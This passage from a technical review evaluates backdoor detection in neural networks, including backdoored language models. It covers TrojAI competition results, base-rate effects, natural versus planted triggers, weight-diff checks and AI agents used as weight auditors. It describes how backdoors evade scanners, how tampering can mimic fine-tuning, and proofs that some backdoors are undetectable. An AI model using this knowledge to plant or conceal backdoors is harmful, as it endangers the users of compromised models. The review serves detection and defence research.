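- a hidden holdout set, for checking whether a detector had become too specialised to the test set

Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on machines with no network connection. For each model, the program had to return a probability that the model had a backdoor. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours. Because the models stayed hidden, teams could not inspect them by hand and had to automate the whole search.

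The 19,264 models included 6,882 for text tasks such as judging the tone of a review, 6,790 image classifiers, 2,568 models for cybersecurity, 1,912 agents trained by trial and error, and 918 models that locate objects in pictures. Only 194 were large language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The test teams made the task harder over time by publishing fewer training models, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

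### Results from 17 rounds

The table gives trigger inversion results for teams from Purdue University, SRI and Indiana University Bloomington. Each entry shows the AUROC, with the cross-entropy in parentheses. Cross-entropy is an error score, so lower is better.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
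| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| Tone of reviews, March 2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | – | 0.95 (0.31) |
| Tone of reviews, April 2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | – | 0.79 (0.79) |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | – | 0.83 (0.51) |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | – | 0.84 (0.60) |
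| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.85 (0.48) | 0.75 (0.59) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |
| Agents in a lava world, July 2023 | – | 1.00 (0.11) | – |
| Agents in varied lava worlds, August 2023 | – | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | 0.99 (0.29) | – |
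| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 (0.65) | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 (0.32) | 1.00 (0.28) | – |

Most of the 30 AUROC results lie between 0.83 and 0.96, but teams can get very different results on the same models. In February 2021, SRI's detector scored 0.93 and Indiana's only 0.61. It is therefore hard to predict how well a program will work just from knowing that it uses trigger inversion. The March 2021 results are less reliable than the others because some of the supposedly clean models in that round were poisoned.

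The two perfect scores on language models, including BAIT's, come from a hidden test set of only 12 models. If six of those models were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

The table leaves out a larger language-model round from October 2024, which had 136 hidden test models. The detectors submitted to that round did little better than guessing, with AUROCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0. Two teams had achieved perfect scores six months earlier on a different set of language models.

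### Cross-entropy and confident mistakes

Indiana's August 2020 result had an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than guessing. Both numbers can be correct because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, while cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

If a detector gives a model a probability *p* of having a backdoor, the cross-entropy for that model is

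−ln(*p*) if the model has a backdoor
−ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

and the score for a round is the average over all models. A program that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2 = 0.693, whatever the models are. TrojAI's early rounds set the target at 0.345, about half of that. A mistake costs more the more confident it is. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and giving it 0.999 costs 6.9.

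Suppose a detector misclassifies 29 of 100 backdoored models and 29 of 100 clean ones, and outputs only the probabilities 0.999999999 and 0.000000001. Each mistake has a log loss of 20.7 and each correct answer a loss of almost zero, so the average loss is 0.29 × 20.7 = 6.0. The AUROC is 0.71. Extreme probabilities like these could therefore produce a result very close to Indiana's.

If the same detector outputs 0.71 and 0.29 instead, it makes the same 58 mistakes and its AUROC is still 0.71, but its cross-entropy falls to 0.60, slightly better than a constant guess.

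The teams soon learned to adjust their probabilities in this way. In the image round of September 2022, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over several submissions, while its AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In a round on PDF malware detectors, the submission with the lowest cross-entropy output only two values, 0 and 0.92, and had an AUROC of 0.958. A submission with more varied outputs reached 0.992. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme switched to AUROC as its main measure because teams were spending so much effort on calibration.

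AUROC only measures how well a detector ranks a collection of models. A hospital that has bought one model has one score and needs a threshold to interpret it. Qiu and colleagues encountered this problem with MNTD, which trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models. MNTD had a good AUROC but was unsuitable for judging a single model, and a slight change in its settings made its AUROC poor too.

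### Overfitting and transfer

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training models that have nothing to do with backdoors. In the image round of February 2021, the test teams looked for this by running each submission on the training models and on the hidden test and holdout models. After a poor first attempt, the team that included Purdue submitted three versions that did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next version did worse on the training models but improved enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target.

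Repeated submissions could also let a team adapt its detector to the hidden test set. Reese and colleagues saw no sign of this in February 2021, since results on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set. In the September 2021 question-answering round, however, the detector with the lowest cross-entropy on the test set scored 0.307 there but 0.436 on the holdout set. Picking the winner on one set of models favours a detector that was partly lucky on that set, so the top leaderboard score probably overstates how well the winner would do on new models.

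Detectors transferred poorly even between similar rounds. The test teams ran the detectors from three consecutive image rounds on the models from all three, which all classified artificial traffic signs on photographs of roads. Most of the detectors that did well in their own round did noticeably worse in the others. One that did well in the December 2020 round did poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 models. The Purdue team's later detectors did better on the earlier rounds, which suggests that experience with more kinds of models helped.

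Transferring detectors between domains was even harder. The test teams could not simply run an image detector on a text model, because each detector was written for one kind of input and task. The underlying idea could carry over, but the researchers had to do substantial new work for each domain. When the test teams tried older image detectors on the September 2022 models, the detectors also could not load them, because PyTorch, the software library behind the models, had changed.

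### Which models and settings cause errors

The test teams also examined which properties of a model make detectors fail. For each detector that did reasonably well, they built a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly, then measured how much each property mattered.

In most rounds, the type of network made little difference to detector performance among well-known types, but the number of classes mattered more. In September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams were right about 86.9% of image classifiers with more than 15 classes and 76.2% of those with fewer. This suggests that backdoors may be harder to detect in a pneumonia classifier with two classes. But the best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.94 on models that classify reviews by tone, which also have only two classes.

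In the same round, detection accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models whose triggers did not include a photo filter that changes the whole image. Small local shapes were harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, which relies on trigger inversion, instead has trouble with large triggers, but several of the detectors in this round did not use that method.

Training length had one of the largest effects on detector accuracy. Among the object-detection models of August 2022, detectors correctly classified 94.1% of those trained for fewer than four epochs and 74.5% of those trained for longer.

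These patterns are correlations in a very sparse sample. The test teams estimated that the properties they could control in February 2021 allowed about 900 million different models, and they had about 300. Some findings also reversed between rounds. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate models were harder to judge in September 2022.

A detector's accuracy can depend as much on its own settings as on the model it inspects. The test teams took a detector from ICSI with an AUROC of 0.987, tried 128 values for each of its six training settings in turn, retrained it each time and applied it to 119 models. The detector's answers were wrong 1% of the time when the teams varied the minimum branch size in its decision trees, 10% when they varied the learning rate, and 21% when they varied the number of features the trees could use. All the values were within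 the developers' recommended ranges. A detector from the Purdue team varied less, with 7% to 9% wrong answers for each of its five settings. An inspector who retrains a published detector for a new kind of model therefore cannot assume that its published accuracy still applies.

Qiu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in ABS, which stimulates single units. ABS missed a backdoor when 11% of the training data were poisoned, even though the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time and the trigger was a small patch, the kind ABS was designed to find.

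### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Many detectors look for a trigger that almost always works, but a backdoor that misclassifies one in three X-rays carrying its trigger can still harm patients. Neural Cleanse, for example, adjusts a candidate trigger until it makes the model assign the target label to more than 99% of clean images. If the attacker's trigger works on only 60% of images, the search has to enlarge the pattern to pass 99%, and the result stands out less from the patterns found for labels without a backdoor.

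Some evidence fits the expectation that reliable backdoors are easier to detect. MM-BD detected one attack much more often when the backdoor worked reliably. In TrojAI's January 2022 text round, a high score on triggered test data was a rough sign of a reliable backdoor. Detectors correctly judged 90.4% of the backdoored models that scored at least 98.8 out of 100 on this data and 72.2% of those that scored lower.

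In other rounds, detectors were less accurate on models whose backdoors worked better. In the object-detection round of February 2023, detection accuracy was 72.4% for the models with the highest scores on triggered images and 91.4% for the rest. Reese and colleagues also report slightly lower accuracy for agents whose backdoor always worked than for those whose backdoor sometimes failed (84.6% against 89.5%), although the margins of error overlap. How well a backdoor works is related to other properties, such as how long the model was trained, and the test teams did not vary it separately in these rounds.

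The programme may also underrepresent weak backdoors. Its teams left another 28,235 models out of the official sets, some because they missed the accuracy requirements and others because they were spares. If those requirements removed many backdoors that worked poorly, the published rates mostly apply to strong ones.

### Combining detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them should work better than using any one alone. The test teams tried this on the first nine rounds, using two statistical methods, LASSO and a support vector machine, to learn how much weight to give each detector's output.

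On the test set, one of the two combinations had the lowest cross-entropy in all nine rounds, but the combinations appear to have been fitted to those same models. On the holdout set, a combination did best in five rounds and a single detector in four. In August 2020, for example, the LASSO combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.267 on the test set to 0.716 on the holdout set, which is worse than assigning every model a probability of 0.5. Reese and colleagues conclude that the best single detectors are currently the more reliable choice.

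One likely reason is that the detectors tended to agree. In each round, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87, and some pairs were nearly identical, often because teams had submitted several versions of the same program. Combining near-copies adds little information and can reinforce the mistakes they share.

A separate analysis grouped similar detectors and kept only those that contributed to a combined detector. For the image round of December 2020, this reduced 17 detectors to four, from three teams. The test teams report that combining detectors helped most when they came from several teams.

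### What published tests cover

TrojAI's hidden models and repeated rounds are unusual. Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, tested their methods. Over 73% used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. The review's conclusion says that these papers used nothing else, but its introduction says only that they used one of the two, so it is unclear how heavily they relied on these collections. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs.

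Papers typically tested a method on three datasets, one to three types of network and up to five attacks. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Most attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images and used a visible trigger. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. Most papers did not discuss how the method affects a clean model, so readers often cannot tell how many false alarms to expect.

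Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with published methods. Spectral signatures did far worse than in the original 2018 experiments. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after the defence averaged 63.5% with 1% of the training set poisoned and 79.6% with 5%.

The number of classes may explain part of the difference. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the training set. If an attacker relabels another 1% as the target class, half of that class is poisoned, which is more than the method's proof allows. At 5%, the poisoned share is about 83%. The same poisoning rate is therefore a much harder test on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The averages also include an attack that keeps the correct labels, and the experiments used every method's default settings. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using the defaults may underestimate some methods.

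In a smaller experiment on sets of ten backdoored models, Neural Cleanse, BAN and UNICORN detected simple patch backdoors in several types of network but missed successful backdoors planted with Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels unchanged. The experiment gives no false-positive rate because it included no clean models.

Results can also vary between runs of the same experiment. When Abad and colleagues ran the same patch attack ten times on one type of network, the attack success rate after the defence varied widely for more than half of the defence methods. A single run can therefore make a method look much better or worse than it usually is.

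### When backdoored models are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, which makes detectors easy to compare but is probably far from the situation of a buyer. If a detector has a true-positive rate of *t* and a false-positive rate of *f*, and a share π of all models is backdoored, then the share of alarms that are correct is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 models are backdoored. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 95 of the backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models are backdoored, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

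The next table shows how the result changes with a lower false-positive rate or a second test. In the rows with two tests, a model counts as flagged only if both tests flag it.

| Check | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% false positives | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| One test, 1% false positives | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| One test, 0.1% false positives | 95 | 100 | 49% |
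| Two independent tests, 5% false positives each | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Two tests, the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 2,498 | 3.5% |

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's, although adding it means missing five more backdoors. Independence is a strong assumption because two detectors may both react to the same natural backdoor in a clean model, and the outputs of TrojAI's detectors were strongly correlated. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, most of the benefit disappears.

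Lowering a detector's false-positive rate usually makes it miss more backdoors. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of the same width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93, a typical good result in TrojAI, would find 67% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 5%, 41% at 1% and only 16% at 0.1%. Under the same assumption, the detector in the example, which finds 95% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 5%, has an AUROC of 0.99. Only five of the 30 results from TrojAI's trigger-inversion teams are that high.

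Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The largest hidden test set in TrojAI had 504 models, about half of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on those clean models could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

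The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many models in use have a backdoor. If the true share were 1 in 100, 16% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, and if it were 1 in 10,000, only 0.2% would be. The share probably also differs between an established vendor's products and anonymous uploads to a public repository, so the chance that an alarm is correct may depend on where the model came from.

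## What a clean scan or an alarm shows

Detection rates describe how a method performs on many models, but a hospital usually has one model and one result. From that result alone, staff cannot conclude that the X-ray classifier is safe because the scan found no trigger, or that someone attacked the model because the scan found one.

### "The scan found nothing, so the model is safe"

Inferring from a clean scan that a model has no backdoor assumes that any backdoor in the model is of a kind the method covers, that the search ran far enough to find it, and that the attacker did not plan for the test.

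An audit can catch every flaw of one kind and miss most of another, even in the same kind of model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to screen radiotherapy planning requests. A request that breaks any of four rules should go to a physicist, and the rest to automated planning. They planted flaws in 18 networks and asked Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to find them from the weights and the written rules, without data or the ability to run code. It identified all 12 networks that had failed to learn one of the rules and all three that used an outdated threshold. But it found only one of three hidden triggers, which sent certain faulty requests to automated planning when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

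An inspector can check which kinds of backdoor a scan detects by planting several kinds in similar models and scanning those. The result applies only to the kinds the inspector thought to plant. Some methods have limits that are known without this check. For example, the standard Neural Cleanse test can never flag a two-class pneumonia model, so a clean result from it is no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor.

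It is easier to check whether the search ran far enough, because it can be repeated. The TrojAI test teams searched for patches that would fool traffic-sign classifiers, running five searches per model from different random starts. With small patches in the background, the median search usually fooled a model on fewer than 20% of images, but some searches on some models did much better. A single run may therefore miss a pattern that another run would find. An unfinished search also doesn't show that a model is clean. In seven early audits that Nusrat and Nusrat ran at the highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 had given no answer after 66 minutes.

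The premise about the attacker is the hardest to support. Attackers who know how a detector works can often adapt a backdoor to evade it. Tests on published backdoors cannot rule this out, because the makers of those backdoors may not have tried to evade this detector.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, in some constructions even with full access to the weights. The proofs concern specially constructed models and don't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, but under the same assumptions they rule out an efficient scanner that detects every backdoor.

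A clean scan still lowers the risk of a backdoor, by an amount that depends on what share of backdoors the scan can detect. Suppose half of all backdoors use patches, and a scan finds 90% of those and no others. It then misses 55% of all backdoors. If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor before the scan, about 1 in 1,800 of those that pass still have one, ignoring false alarms.

### How many queries a search needs

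Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated how many queries the best possible search would need if the inspector sees only the model's answers but can do unlimited computation between queries.

In this setting, the tester has a list of *H* possible models and knows how each would answer every query, but not which of them is under test. A different trigger works on each model. In each query, the tester adds one candidate trigger to a fixed image and sees the predicted label.

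Hwang and Seok constructed two families of models with identical attack success rates for every model and trigger. For each query, the number of models that return each label is also the same in both families. The families differ only in which models return which wrong labels. In the first family, the wrong labels can split most of the list in half at each query, while in the second, an unlucky answer rules out only one model. For *H* of 12 or more, the first family needs log₂(2*H*/3) queries in the worst case and the second needs *H*/3 − 1.

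| Possible models | First family | Second family | Either family, yes/no answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 511 | 1,535 |

Hwang and Seok used trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to confirm the budgets of the two families for 12, 24 and 48 models. The last row comes from the formulas. Two backdoors that work equally well can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

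In the last column, the tester learns only whether the model returned the target label. A pneumonia classifier that returns only "pneumonia" or "normal" falls into this least favourable case.

Real inspectors have a harder task because they don't have a list of possible models, though it may help that many near-copies of a real trigger may also work. Hwang and Seok give a formula for a simple random search in this case. Suppose one in 1,000 candidates works, and every candidate's success rate is at least 20 percentage points above or below the rate that counts as working. Testing 3,689 random candidates on 158 images each, about 583,000 queries in total, then has at least a 95% chance of finding a working trigger. A search that finds nothing is good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of these candidates work, but it provides little evidence about kinds of triggers that the candidates did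 not include.

### "The scan found a trigger, so someone attacked the model"

A pattern that makes the classifier label most pneumonia X-rays "normal" is a real weakness, but it may have arisen by accident. Nusrat and Nusrat cite earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers learned to recognise a metal marker on the patient instead of learning to recognise the disease. Trigger inversion could recover such a marker just as it could recover an attacker's bright square. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

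To find clean models that might nonetheless contain backdoors, the TrojAI test teams took the best detector from each competing team and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Over the first 12 rounds, they listed 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share was 4% to 14% in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. The March 2021 round contributed 36 of the 126, but some of its supposedly clean models were poisoned, so the detectors may have been right about a few of them.

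The misjudged models had often received stronger training against adversarial examples than other clean models. In some rounds, many of them had also been trained on data from the same source. Neither pattern held in every round, and the analysis did not show that the models contained natural backdoors.

A separate experiment tested for natural backdoors directly, using the traffic-sign models of September 2022. The test teams used gradients to search for patches that made each model misclassify signs in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes on the sign and three in the background of the 256×256-pixel images. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it and closely matched the triggers the teams had planted in the poisoned models.

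At this size, only poisoned models had patches with success rates above 80%. In many of these cases, the search had found the planted backdoor. When the search started from a type of sign that the planted trigger affected, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the teams excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and poisoned models had similar results, and no remaining patch of this kind had a success rate above 80%. The planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time.

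A success rate near 100% from a small patch is therefore evidence of a planted backdoor, at least in models like these. The size matters because large background patches, 48 pixels across, had high success rates in clean models too. These models apparently treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. A weaker planted backdoor, with a success rate of perhaps 60%, would fall within the range of natural backdoors.

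Natural backdoors can take forms other than patches. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical satellite image classifier that associates sports fields with schools. Someone could hide a military base from it by building a football pitch there. To look for such weaknesses, the test teams trained a classifier on over a million satellite images and compared its error rates under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The teams had picked the most extreme of 288 time windows, but even so, chance is very unlikely to produce such a large difference. The cause is less certain, since images taken at that hour may also differ in other ways.

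TrojAI has no comparable measurement for language models. Its study of "natural trojans" in language models examined only planted triggers. In one part, the test teams compared a clean model of 9 billion parameters with two backdoored versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". They ran all three models on five prompts containing each word. Each trigger word received more attention in the model backdoored with it than in the other two. Reese and colleagues leave natural backdoors in language models to future work, so it is unknown whether an accidental trigger would attract attention in the same way.

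### Accident or intent

The appearance of a recovered pattern is weak evidence of intent. The antlers that ABS found in two clean models had an obvious connection to the label "deer". A bright square has no such connection to healthy lungs, but a model could still have learned to rely on it by accident, as classifiers did with a metal marker that was also unrelated to lung health.

The training data are more informative. Suppose the scan of the X-ray classifier recovers a bright corner mark, and the developer finds 47 training images with that mark. If all 47 patients were healthy, the network may have learned a coincidental link between the mark and the "normal" label. If radiologists find pneumonia in images labelled "normal", those labels are wrong, but either a careless export or an attack could have caused the errors. If no training image has the mark, the cause is more likely to be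 the training process or later changes to the weights.

The developer could also retrain the network several times on a verified copy of the data. The data probably explain the weakness if it keeps returning, while tampering outside the data becomes more likely if it never does. To establish intent, investigators would still need records of who changed the data, the code or the weights. Microsoft attributes backdoor-like behaviour to either malicious activity or "benign failures".

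A natural backdoor may need fixing even if nobody intended it. A patient whose pneumonia is missed suffers the same harm whether or not the backdoor was planted, and anyone who discovers the pattern can exploit it. Natural backdoors can also cause more errors in everyday use than planted ones, because a metal marker may appear on X-rays every day, while an attacker chooses a rare trigger to avoid discovery.

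### After a repair

Removing a backdoor does not show that the model is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair that appears to work.

A test can miss such a remainder in the small X-ray network. Suppose a repair weakens the corner unit's output weight from −4 to −1. The marked pneumonia image with a cloudiness of 0.9 now scores 2 × 1.8 − 1 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, so the network correctly answers "pneumonia" and the repair passes the test. But the backdoor still works on milder cases. An image with a cloudiness of 0.6 scores 1.4 without the mark and −0.6 with it, so the mark changes the network's answer from "pneumonia" to "normal".

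Hwang and Seok note that other patterns may activate the same backdoor. A repair that blocks one recovered pattern can therefore leave others working. The model may also have a second backdoor that the repair did not affect. After a repair, the inspector has to run the full scan again, test the old trigger and variations of it on many kinds of patient, and check that ordinary accuracy has not fallen. Even then, a clean result depends on the same three premises as before.

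### Comparing a model with its original weights

The most direct way to check whether someone altered a model after its developer released it is to subtract the original weights from the delivered ones. Most differences will be legitimate, because vendors often fine-tune a base model. Some tampering changes a few weights a lot, unlike fine-tuning, which usually makes small changes across many weights.

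The total size of the weight changes does not distinguish fine-tuning from tampering. Suppose fine-tuning changes a million weights by 0.001 each, and tampering changes 100 weights by 0.1 each. The usual measure of total change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 1 in both cases. But the largest single change is 100 times bigger in the tampered model, so an inspector should look at how the changes are distributed.

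Microsoft researchers planted backdoors in language models by editing a few units. In November 2026, the company then recommended comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

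The rule has exceptions in both directions. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes tampering spread over hundreds of millions of weights, which looked like ordinary fine-tuning even when compared with the original weights. Legitimate changes can also be concentrated in a few weights. Opus 5.5 repaired 16 of Nusrat and Nusrat's flawed networks by changing a median of only three weights, while repairing the networks by fine-tuning changed nearly every weight. An inspector who saw only the weight differences might mistake a three-weight repair for tampering.

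The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. If the vendor trained the X-ray classifier from scratch, there is no base model, and the hospital can compare only successive versions of the classifier. Similarly, Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a matching checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows that the file is the expected one, not that the model behaves safely.

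### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft also advised companies that host or sell models to have advanced AI agents inspect the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, called the idea promising. But he said Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs to support confidence in it at the scale of a large company.

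*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the article, reports detection rates for two AI auditors tested on 114 models with edited weights and 103 clean ones. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with. Each audit was limited to two hours.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
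|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found more of the edited models than Opus 5.5 did, but it never cleared a model, so a buyer could not use it to confirm that a model is clean. Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones. A "clean" verdict from it therefore lowers the odds that a model was edited by a factor of only about 2.3.

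Alarms were more informative, since each auditor flagged at most two clean models. But the sample is too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. With one false alarm in 103 models, Astra's true false-positive rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if tampered models are rare.

Zeng and colleagues also used the auditors' analysis and their own knowledge of the edits to build a fixed test that combines five measurements of the weights. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The edited models used to develop and evaluate the test all came from the same family of edits to three base models, so the results don't show how well the test or the auditors would detect other kinds of tampering. Kirkwood similarly cautioned that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it.

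AI auditors did worse in other settings. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra had only the weights of two adapters, without programming tools, and had to decide which adapter contained a backdoor. It chose correctly in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, about what guessing would achieve. It did not identify the trigger word or the planted behaviour in any of the 64 trials. Access to tools may explain part of the difference from the Microsoft results, but the two experiments also used different backdoors.

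An auditor that reads only a model's outputs can mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor examined 36 outputs at a time and judged whether the model followed a hidden rule. It answered yes in all ten runs on a backdoored model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one. Comparing the model's behaviour on the same tasks in different contexts looked more promising, though the researchers present this only as a proof of concept.

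A vague verdict can be as uninformative as a false alarm. Tanveer's scanner, which combines automated checks of weights, activations and outputs, labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was always correct in this collection, which Tanveer used to develop the scanner, but a hospital whose model was labelled "suspicious" would have learned very little.

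## Computing, data and time a scan requires

Repeating a scan or adding a second detector can make a verdict more reliable, but it requires more resources. These include computing time, memory, clean data, reference models, and the hours someone spends preparing the scan and checking its result. Published papers mostly report computing time, which may not be the largest requirement.

### Clustering the training set

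Clustering methods run every training example through the network once and store the activations of at least one layer. The time grows with the number of examples, and the memory grows with the number of examples times the number of units in the layer. For 112,120 chest X-rays, a layer with 1,024 units produces about 115 million activations. At four bytes each, they take 0.46 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

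Width matters more for methods that use the full covariance of the activations, because they compare every pair of units. Doubling the width doubles the memory for the activations but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Retraining the network usually takes more computing time than the analysis before it. The most reliable check on a suspicious cluster is to retrain without the examples in it, and the spectral method also ends with retraining. If the original training took ten hours, the inspection takes at least about ten hours, however fast the clustering is.

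### Labels times steps

Trigger inversion needs no training set, but methods such as Neural Cleanse repeat the search for every label:

time ≈ labels × starting points × steps per search × time per step

Scan time can be estimated for an X-ray model with two labels and a photograph classifier with 1,000, assuming that both use 224×224-pixel images and need 6 billion operations to classify each one. A search step processes 32 images and takes three times as many operations per image because it also computes gradients. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 6 trillion operations per second completes a step in about 0.1 seconds, so a 1,000-step search takes about 100 seconds per label.

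| Estimated time | Two labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One starting point per label | 3 minutes | 28 hours |
| Five starting points per label | 17 minutes | 5.8 days |

For the X-ray model, even the short search cannot show whether there is a backdoor, because Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is always 0.67 with two labels. The transferability test works with two labels, but it searches separately for each clean image. With 20 images per class, ten searches per image, 1,000 steps per search and 0.02 seconds per step, it would take about 2.2 hours.

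ABS scales differently because it stimulates individual units. Its first stage takes time proportional to the number of units, the number of values it tries for each and the number of clean images. With 10,000 units, 20 values and one image per label, the two-label model requires 400,000 partial runs of the network. If each run takes half as long as classifying an image, this stage lasts about three minutes on the same GPU. ABS then runs a search on each of the ten highest-ranked units, which adds 17 minutes at 100 seconds per search. With 1,000 labels, and therefore 1,000 images, the first stage would take 28 hours.

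### Measured times for image classifiers

In the original Neural Cleanse experiments, scanning a face classifier with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label on an Nvidia Titan X GPU, or 5.2 hours in total. Scanning larger face classifiers with 2,622 labels could take up to 17 days, or about 560 seconds per label. These classifiers had twice as many layers, and their images had 19 times as many pixels. The estimate above of 100 seconds per label lies between the two per-label times.

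A shortcut reduced the scan time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The program stopped the searches for all labels after 35 minutes, then completed them only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. It still found the target label but wrongly flagged nine others.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed eight methods on a computer with an Intel i9-12900K processor and two Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs. The table shows four of them, including the team's own DFBScanner, which ran without a GPU. The times exclude loading the model and the data.

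| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 labels | Traffic signs, 43 labels | TinyImageNet, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6.4 minutes | 73 minutes (est.) | Over 24 hours (est.) |
| FeatureRE | 6.3 minutes | 48 minutes (est.) | 14 hours (est.) |
| MM-BD | 16 seconds | 66 seconds | 30 minutes |
| DFBScanner | 1.1 milliseconds | 1.0 milliseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |

For the entries marked "est.", the team searched only the suspected target label, so the all-label times are apparently extrapolated. MM-BD's times come close to the simple scaling rule. Scanning 43 labels took about four times as long as scanning 10. TinyImageNet has 20 times as many labels as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels per image, so the rule predicts an 80-fold increase, but the measured increase was 111-fold.

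BAN perturbs all the weights at once, so it doesn't have to search through the labels one by one. Xu and colleagues compared its speed on ResNet18 with that of BTI-DBF, which also avoids this search.

| Images | BAN | BTI-DBF | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.95 seconds | 76.90 seconds | 1.37 times |
| ImageNet200 | 1,132.85 seconds | 5,792.51 seconds | 5.11 times |

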